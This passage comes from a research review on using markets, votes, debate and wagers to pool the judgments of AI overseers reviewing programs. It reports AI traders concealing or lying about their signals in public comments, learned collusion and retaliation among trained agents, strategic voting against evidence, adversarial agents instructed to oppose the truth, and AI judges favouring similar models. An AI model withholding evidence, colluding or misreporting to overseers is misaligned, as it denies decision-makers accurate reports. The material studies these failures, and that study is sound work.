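In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with three of the strongest models then available: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three of the teams every trader was the same model, and the fourth team had one of each. In the table, "right" means the closing price was within 0.1 of the true value, and "wrong" means it was within 0.1 of the opposite value.

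| Version | Right, January | Right, April | Near 0.5, January | Near 0.5, April | Wrong, January | Wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models got all 144 medium markets right, compared with 86.8% for the four most capable teams in January. However, the last trader doesn't have to infer anything in the medium version, because trader 3 always trades last and its information, that C is false, settles the question. The perfect score shows that a frontier model will act on conclusive evidence, which is necessary for an oversight market. Because the trading order never changed, the score doesn't show whether the other traders would have respected the same evidence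 if trader 1 had held it and trader 3 had traded last.

The hard version is a better test of inference, and progress on it was modest. The newer models' prices were right in 51.4% of markets and wrong in 18.8%, compared with 43.8% and 16.0% for the best January teams. With only four teams in each group, neither difference is strong evidence of a change. The wrong prices are worrying because this version adds a third part to the two-part program, so a wrong price corresponds to a market pricing a faulty program as sound.

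A single trade that is too large could cause such an error. If the market opens at 0.5, trader 1 should sell until the price is 0.25. If it instead sells until the price is close to 0, the other traders will reasonably conclude that it has seen a false fact, and they will have no reason to push the price back up.

In the very hard version, only 24 of the 144 markets were right, while 95 ended near 0.5. The newer models were much less likely than the average January team to be confidently wrong, but no more likely to find the answer. A price of 0.5 at least shows a decision-maker that the market has failed, whereas a price near 1 for a security worth 0 could cause real harm.

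OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since April, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with them. The original results on the hardest version may well be out of date.

### Reasoning about what others know

Galanis compares these results with the limits of human reasoning. In 2001 Weber had people play the dirty faces puzzle for money. Almost all of them played as theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the solution took more steps. In 2015 Kneeland estimated from a different kind of game that about 93% of players were rational in the basic sense of choosing a best response to some belief. Only 44% were third-order rational, meaning they also acted as if others were rational and believed others to be rational, and 22% were fourth-order rational.

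The January models failed at about the same depth as people, though the comparison is rough because no people traded in these four markets. The April models tended to stop near 0.5, perhaps because they didn't find the argument, or perhaps because they found it but doubted that the other traders had.

In the second case, stopping near 0.5 can be the right decision. Suppose trader 3 thinks that, if C were false, trader 2 would have had only a 25% chance of noticing what the first trade implied. Trader 2's inaction then raises the probability that C is true only from 0.50 to 0.57, so trader 3 should stop at a price of 0.43. Trader 3 should push the price below 0.1 only if it is at least 89% sure that trader 2 would have noticed. Such doubts don't arise in Ostrovsky's theorem, because in equilibrium every trader knows the others' strategies. Real overseers would have to learn how much to trust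 each other's reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that models are better at the calculation than at judging how deeply others think. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one game, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who picks exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who picks exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. Someone who expects the other player to pick 70 should pick 68, someone who expects 68 should pick 66, and so on for ten levels.

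The models remained accurate at all ten levels when the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. They did much worse when they had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. When they made mistakes, they had usually misjudged how many steps the opponent would reason, and had rarely responded badly to the move they expected. Traders in a market have only each other's past moves to go on, and usually far fewer than 30. A decision-maker could help by publishing a record of how each overseer has traded in markets with known answers.

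Accuracy also depends on who can see whom. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave nine models puzzles in which ten people each try to work out something about themselves from what they can see of the others and from the others' answers. Most models did well when each person could see everyone else, even if the story was new. Accuracy dropped sharply for all nine when each person could see only a random selection of the others.

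A simple counting rule solves the first kind of puzzle, and a model that recognises the type can apply it. No such rule covers the second kind, where the solver has to track what each person considers possible. Overseers that have read different parts of a codebase face the second kind. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old. Gabay and colleagues produced their answer key with a short program that eliminates impossible cases. They suggest testing models that have external memory for tracking those cases. An overseer that could write and run such a program would probably have done much better, if it knew what everyone could see.

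### Withholding in public comments

Galanis asked each trader for a private note to its future self and, in half the markets, for a comment that the other traders could read. The private notes averaged 84 words and the comments 40. For each comment, he had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the trader stated its signal truthfully, left it out or lied about it.

The traders were less truthful when the market was harder. The odds of a less truthful comment were about four times as high in the very hard version as in the easy one, even though candour would have helped most in the very hard version. Feedback from the first wave more than doubled these odds, although it contained no advice to conceal anything.

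Traders were most secretive in round 1 and more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when the three lengths of market ended. The theory of delay does not fully explain this timing, because the pattern also appears within nine-round markets. In round 6 of those markets, the odds of a less truthful comment were 46% lower than in round 1, even though the trader who commented then had another turn in round 9. Traders 1 and 2 were not detectably more truthful in their last turns, in rounds 7 and 8, than in round 1.

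Galanis concludes that the models were reacting to round numbers that might mark the end of a market, rather than planning. A simpler explanation is that rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belong to trader 3, and he acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. The prompt he reproduces gives only the length of the current market, so it is hard to see why a trader in a nine-round market would have expected it to end after six.

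Either way, this was not the behaviour of a trader that looks ahead to its own last turn. The silence of traders 1 and 2 is weaker evidence, because a trader neither loses nor gains by commenting honestly on its last turn. Traders told to ignore future rounds had no financial reason to hide anything, yet they were about as secretive as those told to plan ahead. Concealment looks more like a habit that models have picked up for competitive markets than a financial calculation. If so, telling overseers to care only about the current trade won't make them more open.

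None of this measures whether the traders delayed their trades, which is what the theory is mainly about. A model that can plan over many turns might delay its trades. The mostly small January models showed no planning, but that is little evidence that stronger models won't plan.

### Herding and bubbles

A trader can also put too much weight on what others do. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence and copy earlier decisions, so later decisions add no information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their own evidence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports the figures for one experiment whose original subjects were financial professionals. The models followed their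 own evidence 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

A trader that follows its own signal helps a market of overseers by putting new evidence into the price, but it may also fail to learn from the other traders, as happened in Galanis's harder markets. Instructions can change how much a trader relies on its own signal. Hansen and Lee found that models told explicitly to maximise profit herded when it was rational to do so.

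Other experiments use assets whose value every trader can work out, so they test whether traders keep prices near that value more than whether markets pool evidence. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a design that reliably produces bubbles among human traders, and found that language models mostly kept the price near the asset's real value. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), by contrast, prices rose above the real value in the early rounds and later fell back. The results evidently depend on the models and the set-up.

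The type of market may also matter. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) had models trade in double auctions. Prices approached the equilibrium more slowly than they do with human traders, or never reached it. With an automated market maker, AI traders don't have to guess when someone will accept an offer, which is one of Galanis's reasons for using one.

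### Collusion among AI traders

AI traders might also learn to hold back together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in 2025 that simulated speculators trained by reinforcement learning could keep their profits high by under-reacting to what they knew, without communicating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two ways this happened, both of which made prices less informative. In some cases, the speculators punished anyone who traded too aggressively. In others, they had all learned the same bias against aggressive trading, so they didn't need the threat of punishment.

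In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) looked for the same behaviour in language models. Two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and place orders, while other people's orders arrive at random. A market maker sees only the total of all the orders and uses it to set the price. Each trader orders 0.71 shares per unit of value if they compete and 0.53 if they act as a cartel, which earns them 12.5% more in total. By the model's formulas, the total order would account for 67% of the variation in the asset's value under competition and 53% under a cartel.

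Traders may trade little because they have formed a cartel or because they are cautious. To tell which, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader to be more aggressive for one period in the copy, and compared the other trader's response in the two versions. A cartel member would retaliate, but none of the language models did so unless the prompt told them to, even when they could see each other's orders. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

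Tran and Yu trained a very small model by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, and in one market its profits reached the level of a cartel. But it had only learned to order exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. It never reacted to its rival, and it traded the same way when alone. A decision-maker who saw such profits might suspect collusion and separate the traders, which would change nothing. Varying the markets used in training would make more sense.

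Retaliation did emerge in a different game, where two firms set prices. Tran and Yu trained the same small model against a rival that often undercut it, and the model learned to match the rival's cuts. Two copies of the trained model then kept prices high when they played each other, though nobody had trained them to collude. In four of nine training runs, a firm that cut its price by 10% lost money because the other cut its price too. Overseers trained against each other could acquire similar habits by accident.

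A cartel would be harder to sustain in a market of overseers than in these markets. If overseers that have read the same code take turns trading under an LMSR, colluding would be as hard to sustain as withholding information, because the next overseer to trade could take the profit.

Larger groups also seem to collude less. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient AI agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level, three kept them 36% above it, four 11% and five only 3%. Pairing agents that had different amounts of data cut the two-agent figure from 22% to 7%, but pairing models of different sizes only cut it to 21%. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) likewise found that groups of different models were not always less prone to collude than copies of one model. A mixed panel may still be worth having because copies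 of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but a decision-maker shouldn't count on it to prevent collusion.

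## Markets compared with votes and debate

Unlike a vote, a market needs a subsidy, an automated market maker and traders that can interpret prices, so a decision-maker would want evidence that the market does better. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for voting in 1785. If voters are each right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. For independent overseers that are each right 80% of the time, a majority is right 89.6% of the time with three, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven.

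The result also works in reverse. If each overseer has only a 40% chance of recognising a subtle fault, a majority of eleven will recognise it only 25% of the time.

### Why an honest overseer might vote against its evidence

Condorcet assumed that people vote according to their own evidence. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voting this way may not be an equilibrium, even when all the voters want the group to be right. A vote matters only when it changes the result, which happens only when the other votes are close. A strategic voter should therefore consider what a close vote would imply about the others' evidence.

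Suppose three reviewers read a program that has an even chance of being faulty. Each independently finds evidence of a fault in 60% of faulty programs and, by mistake, in 5% of sound ones. The panel rejects the program if at least two of them vote "fault". A reviewer that finds nothing puts the chance of a fault at 0.30, so its honest vote is "sound". But its vote changes the result only if the other two disagree, which means one of them found something. That one finding outweighs the two reviewers who found nothing, because reviewers often miss faults but rarely raise false alarms. The chance of a fault is then 0.68, so the reviewer should vote "fault" despite finding nothing.

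If all three reason this way and vote "fault" whatever they have seen, the result no longer depends on the evidence. In a better equilibrium, one reviewer always votes "fault" and the other two vote honestly.

| Votes needed to reject | How the reviewers vote | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | All honestly | 65% | 99% | 82% |
| Two | One always votes "fault" | 84% | 90% | 87% |
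| One | All honestly | 94% | 86% | 90% |

The rule in the last row matches what someone with all three reviewers' evidence would decide, and honest voting is an equilibrium under it. But the decision-maker has to know how often reviewers miss faults and raise false alarms before choosing the right rule. If the same reviewers traded honestly in a market, they would bring the price to 0.68 after one finding and 0.98 after two, and the decision-maker could choose a threshold later.

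A decision-maker could also reward each overseer based on whether its own vote was right, so it would no longer matter whose vote was decisive. Like a market, this requires the ground truth.

### When every overseer has a veto

Requiring every overseer to approve a program before its release may be less safe than requiring a majority. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that juries that must be unanimous to convict can convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority vote. A larger jury doesn't eliminate the problem.

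Suppose five overseers are each independently right 80% of the time, half of all programs are faulty, and the overseers consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. If any one of them can block a release, the vote of an overseer that judges a program faulty matters only when the other four approve. If those four are voting honestly, the program is 64 times as likely to be sound as faulty, even counting the overseer's own judgment, so it should approve too. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all overseers use the same strategy, an overseer that judges a program faulty still approves it 56% of the time. With eleven overseers, this rises to 79%.

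| Rule | Faulty released, 5 overseers | Sound released, 5 overseers | Faulty released, 11 overseers | Sound released, 11 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.03% | 33% | almost 0 | 9% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 11% | 63% | 14% | 63% |
| Majority | 6% | 94% | 1% | 99% |

With strategic voters, unanimity does worse than a majority vote on both faulty and sound programs. More cautious overseers would do better. Five overseers who wanted to be 90% sure that a program was sound would release only 0.5% of faulty programs, although that share would rise towards 0.8% as the panel grew.

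The problem largely disappears if overseers with the same aim can tell each other what they found before voting, because they have no reason to lie. It is unclear whether current models vote strategically, but a developer who rewarded overseers for the panel's verdict during training would give them a reason to learn to do so.

### What a ballot, a price and an argument can carry

A ballot in a yes-or-no vote carries one bit of information, while a price can carry a probability and an argument can contain the evidence itself. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) measured how much this difference matters by dividing evidence among language models.

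In a monitoring task, three agents each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time. The readings were conditionally independent, so each agent's probability contained everything useful about its reading. Combining these probabilities with a simple formula gave the exact answer in all 32 cases.

In a matching task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. If two connectors are equally likely, an agent that knows only which one the customer ordered puts the chance of a match at 0.5, as in the program with mismatched units. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When software instead forwarded the specifications to a model, the model got all 60 right.

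Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as

H(Y | reports) − H(Y | evidence),

where Y is the answer and H is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reasoner. The loss is zero for the sensor readings and ln 2, the largest possible for a yes-or-no question, for the connectors. In nine versions of another task, it predicted the actual cost of sharing probabilities to within 0.02 for the larger of the two main models.

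The reporting loss is also zero in the two-part program, because two reports of 0.5 show that both reviewers found the feature. The formula for combining the sensor readings would still get that case wrong, because it assumes conditional independence. Some of the 16 errors in the matching task may have the same cause, and a trader that worked out what each report implied might have avoided them.

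Agents in a conversation can also ask each other for the one detail they need, which traders in an ordinary market can't do. In a lookup task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with up to 64 yes-or-no entries. If the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, it has to send every entry, which takes up to 64 bits. If the other agent sends the code first, the question takes at most 6 bits and the reply takes 1. With a limit of 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the models answered all 100 cases correctly when the code came first, and 74 when software sent as many manual entries as would fit. The advantage disappeared when software packed the whole manual into a compact encoding.

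A model may not use the evidence it receives. One model given a complete manual of 1,024 entries answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it had more room to reason. A smaller model did not send the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

These results favour sharing evidence over trading on it when the overseers are honest and the evidence is short enough to send. The agents had no reason to hide anything, and they couldn't alter the facts they selected because software copied them. The case for a market is stronger when overseers need an incentive to reveal what they know, or when the decision-maker can't understand the evidence.

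### How many forecasters is a panel worth?

Whichever method the decision-maker chooses, overseers that make the same mistakes add less than their number suggests. Suppose N forecasters each make errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

[Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

If M forecasters had independent errors, the variance of their average error would be v/M. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

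M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

As N grows, M approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports r = 0.70 for ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on two-choice questions from a test of common misconceptions. The ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a thousand copies would still be equivalent to about 1.4. Market accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40, while a single copy alone was right 70.2% of the time.

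Such a correlation can make a vote less accurate. Suppose each overseer is right 80% of the time, but all of them make the same mistake on 15% of programs and err independently on the rest. The correlation between their mistakes is about 0.71, and a majority of five is right 84.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more overseers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 85%.

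The formula is a rough guide to a market because it describes an average, and a market price is not an average. The formula also counts shared difficulty as correlation. If some questions are hard for all the models, errors will cluster on those questions even if the models share no particular misconception.

The correlation was lower between models from different families, averaging 0.40 across four families. At that level, ten forecasters would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, was cheaper than using several families and lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no detectable loss of accuracy.

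Part of the correlation comes from preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models have preferred. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version. But it also raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%. A majority of three fully independent voters at the old accuracy would be right only about 76% of the time, so a decision-maker would do better with a single copy of the larger model after preference training.

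### Shared mistakes among different models

Evidence from many more models suggests that buying models from several companies helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

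Shared errors can badly mislead a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure exaggerates what a better method could recover, because one of 15 models will sometimes get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

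A market that pays out according to the ground truth rewards a lone overseer for contradicting the others when it is right. But the overseer needs enough confidence to bet and enough money to move the price. In a debate, it can present its evidence, and a single convincing piece may be enough. Neither method helps when all the overseers have missed the same fault.

The judge in a debate can also have blind spots in common with the models it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity as

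(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree at least 81% of the time. All nine AI judges in the experiment gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

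Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks another model's mistake as correct when it makes the same mistake, so it overestimates models less accurate than itself. It also marks down more accurate models when they are right and it is wrong. Overseers that agree with the judge may therefore win a debate partly because they share its mistakes.

### A market and a debate among the same models

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* also compares a market directly with a debate. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the same questions by each method. Some were honest, and the rest were adversarial, with instructions to work out the truth and then oppose it. The debate had no separate judge. Each agent answered, read the others' answers and reasoning, and answered again.

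| Honest agents | Adversarial agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market with one adversary, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. With nine adversaries, the market did clearly better. One likely reason is that agents carried their winnings and losses across 50 questions, so an agent that regularly bet against the truth had less money to bet later. In a debate, an adversary could argue as forcefully on the last question as on the first.

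Neither method did well against a majority of adversaries. Random guessing would be right half the time on these questions, and a single honest agent did better than every market in the table. The paper also reports 67.6% as the accuracy of a market with no adversaries, and other markets of ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%, so small differences mean little.

The trading rule put the market at a disadvantage. An agent with $100 that was 90% sure of an answer priced at 0.50 would spend only $40, which would raise the price to 0.66. A profit-maximising trader would spend all $100 and raise it to 0.82. If the price of an answer rose above an agent's confidence in it, the agent did nothing, although it should have pushed the price back down. The agents were also badly overconfident, usually claiming to be 90–100% sure.

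A market with one honest agent and nine adversaries was right 75.2% of the time when the adversaries followed a rule not to bet if the true answer's price was already above 0.65, up from 58.4% without the rule. The paper presents this as evidence that the rising cost of moving an LMSR price deters manipulation. But the researchers programmed the adversaries to stop, so the result shows only how the market performs when they do. An overseer that cared more about the decision than about money might keep betting.

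### Market making with one model in both roles

*AI safety via market making* proposed training one model to predict a person's final opinion and another to change the prediction. *From Competition to Coordination* tried a version without training or payment. One copy of a model gave a probability and its reasoning, another wrote a sentence intended to change that probability as much as possible, and the first copy answered again. They repeated this until the first copy had answered ten times or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

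Accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. On the test of common misconceptions, it rose by 17.0 percentage points for Llama 70B, 13.7 for Qwen 8B and 2.5 for GPT-4.1, but fell by 0.9 for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. On questions about justice, Qwen 14B gained 20.1 points and GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.6.

The baseline was the model's first answer, so the gains may come just from letting the model reconsider. A fair test would let it reconsider the same number of times without an opponent. The stopping rule is also loose, because it treats successive probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as settled even though the model has changed its answer.

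The paper mentions an advantage of up to 8 points over debate but gives no detailed figures. Since both copies had the same knowledge, the experiment shows how well one model can examine its own opinion, but little about how well market making would combine evidence from several overseers.

### Wagers as weights

A decision-maker can pay overseers for accuracy without making them trade. In WALLA, the wagering mechanism that Luo and colleagues designed, each overseer's wager sets the weight of its probability in the group's forecast. Once the answer is known, overseer i receives

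wᵢ × (sᵢ − Bᵢ − c wᵢ),

where wᵢ is its wager, sᵢ is a proper score for its report, Bᵢ is a baseline that depends only on the other overseers, and c is a positive number chosen by the decision-maker. In one version, the baseline is the average of the others' scores, weighted by their wagers.

Honesty is a dominant strategy, or the best choice whatever the others do, because an overseer's report affects only its own score, sᵢ, and a proper score rewards honesty. An older mechanism compared each forecaster with an average that included its own score, so a forecaster could gain by lying if forecasters learned from each other's reports.

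If an overseer wagers w and expects to beat the baseline by A, its expected payment is wA − cw², where c is a positive constant. This is highest at w = A/(2c). An overseer that doesn't expect to beat the baseline should wager nothing. If c = 0.5 and the score is 1 minus the squared error, an overseer that believes in a fault with probability 0.9 should wager 0.16 when the others all report 0.5, but only 0.01 when they all report 0.8. The second wager is smaller, even though the overseer is equally confident, because its report adds much less to what the others have reported.

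In the experiments, small networks learned from past payments how much each model should wager. Luo and colleagues compared the results with those from giving every model equal weight and those from a central system that could read every model's internal activations.

| Models and evidence | Equal weights | Wagers | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, one with a relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
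| Four different models, no private evidence | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, one with a relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| As above, and another with an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

On medical questions, the wagers achieved most of the benefit of central weighting even though each model kept its evidence and internal activations private. In another test, the private evidence often made the correct forecast less certain, so the best-informed model could look the least confident. Weighting models by their confidence then worked much worse than weighting them equally, while the wagers still identified the informed model. An overseer that has found a reason for doubt could likewise be the best informed but look the least confident.

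At most one model had relevant private evidence in each case, so the wagers only needed to identify that model. Trading combines two halves of an answer in the two-part program, which no set of weights could do.

### Voting rules that learn from past answers

A vote can also give some overseers more weight than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that, when models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy x on a two-option question is

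ln(x/(1 − x)).

A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one accurate model should outvote five weak ones. Estimating accuracy normally requires an answer key, but Ai and colleagues also show how to estimate it from how often the models agree with each other.

Another of their rules uses the models' past answers more directly. It builds on surprisingly popular voting, which picks the answer that is more popular than one would predict from the voters' own answers. That can help when most people have the same misconception. But Ai and colleagues prove that when models' errors are independent, an inverse version does better on their measure. This version makes the predictions as if each model had given a different answer from its actual one.

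Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random. If both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. In the past record, the first two models always agree, while the guessers' answers predict nothing. The inverse rule therefore favours the first two models' answer and is always right in this example. A majority vote with ties broken at random is right seven times in eight, and surprisingly popular voting is right three times in four.

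The inverse rule treats regular agreement as a sign of accuracy. This is reasonable if errors are independent, but two copies of one model with the same blind spot would look exactly like the two perfect models in the example. The rule could then give extra weight to the overseers whose agreement is the weakest evidence of accuracy.

In tests on real models, the rules still usually beat a majority vote by only a small margin, even though the models' errors probably weren't independent. With four fairly strong models on a general-knowledge test, the majority vote was right 89.3% of the time, the weighted vote 90.4% and the best single model 91.0%. Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy to between 88.5% and 88.6%. On questions where at least two of the strong models chose the same wrong answer, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time and the majority vote 17.2%.

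### When debate helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when an AI judge benefits from debate. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions. In the debate, a critic as strong as the solver said whether it agreed with the solution and why. They compared this with one-sided advice, in which the solver defended its answer without a critic.

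Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. It raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't help the judge as much as debate did.

In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also did less checking when it had a critic. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had checked the solution itself 67–82% of the time with one-sided advice but only 16–31% of the time in a debate. A decision-maker can measure both the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's checking in advance, on problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis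 because it rests on only five pairs.

The judge's performance did not detectably differ between reading a longer debate and reading only the critic's opening statement, so a decision-maker who needs one verdict can probably skip the rebuttals.

Debate may be more useful to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected by chance. One-sided advice didn't help.

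Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, but that drop could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining the answers of several judges who had read the same debate. Among people, the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and discussion among the judges did not improve it further. Among AI judges, requiring three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss occurred in panels where two of the three judges started with the correct belief.

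These judges followed the majority, which is a different problem from strategic voting under unanimity. When the panel had to agree, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas panels of seven copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion. The judges' starting beliefs came from instructions in the prompt, so judges with real evidence might be harder to sway.

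### Which experiments divide the evidence

A market of overseers is meant to combine different pieces of evidence, but most of these experiments only combine opinions about the same material.

| Experiment | Methods compared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | Market and debate | The same question for everyone |
| *From Competition to Coordination* | Market making and a first answer | The same question for both copies |
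| Ai and colleagues | Several voting rules | The same question for everyone |
| Elasky and colleagues | Debate and one-sided advice | The judge sees the whole problem and the solution |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, one-sided advice, voting and discussion | Judges on a panel read the same debate |
| Luo and colleagues | Wagers and other weights | In some tests, one model has the relevant evidence |
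| Chu and Shen | Probability reports and messages | Each agent has a different part |

Galanis also divided the evidence among AI traders, but compared the market's results only with theoretical predictions. Among groups of people in the laboratory, an iterated poll beat a double auction when the information was complex, so a market won't necessarily do better than simpler methods.

None of these experiments runs a market, a vote and a debate on the same divided evidence. Chu and Shen's matching task would be a good starting point, because its answer is known and an ideal reasoner's forecast is easy to calculate. A fair test would also give some agents a reason to conceal what they know. Otherwise, the agents could just send each other the specifications, and the test would leave out the concealment that market payments are supposed to overcome.

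## Evidence from working prediction markets

Researchers don't know what the traders in a working market knew, so they can only check how often the market was right and whether it beat other forecasts. But these markets show what happens when traders care about the outcome, and when managers may not want to hear the forecast.

### Employees who bet on their own company's projects

Markets inside companies are the closest human parallel to a market of AI overseers, because employees bet on their own or their colleagues' work. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studies markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies the third company as Koch Industries and compares the markets' errors with those of the companies' experts.

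| Company | Traders | Questions compared | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,465 | Demand for its products | 27% lower than the experts' |
| Ford | 902 | Weekly car sales | 26% lower |
| Koch | 57 | Economic figures | 8–9% lower |

Ford's experts were the markets' most serious competition, because the company planned its production around their forecasts. But that comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. At Google and Koch, the experts only chose the ranges or thresholds for the contracts, and they may not have put much effort into the choice. The markets still did well considering how little they paid traders. Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 per active trader each quarter, and Koch offered only recognition.

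Google's employees were too optimistic, above all about deadlines. A contract that paid 1 if a project finished on time was overpriced by about 0.24, after allowing for other pricing errors. Prices on product quality and demand showed no clear optimism. Some employees may have bet on their own projects to impress management, but mood also played a part. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the prices of contracts on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points, and the effect faded within days.

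Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on good outcomes, and their inside knowledge earned them no reliable profit. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but had less reason to favour a particular project, were less optimistic and made more money. Successful traders tended to keep trading while unsuccessful ones dropped out, and the optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied.

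This is encouraging for a market in which a few overseers have a stake in approval. But prices in Google's markets improved because many other knowledgeable employees could bet against the optimists. A panel made up only of copies of the system under review would have no such traders.

### Why some companies stopped listening

Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager for a new project, and employees in a prediction market bet heavily that it would fail again. In response, an executive joked at a company meeting about the lack of "brown-nosing", then announced changes to the plan. Google filled the post that quarter, though it might have done so anyway.

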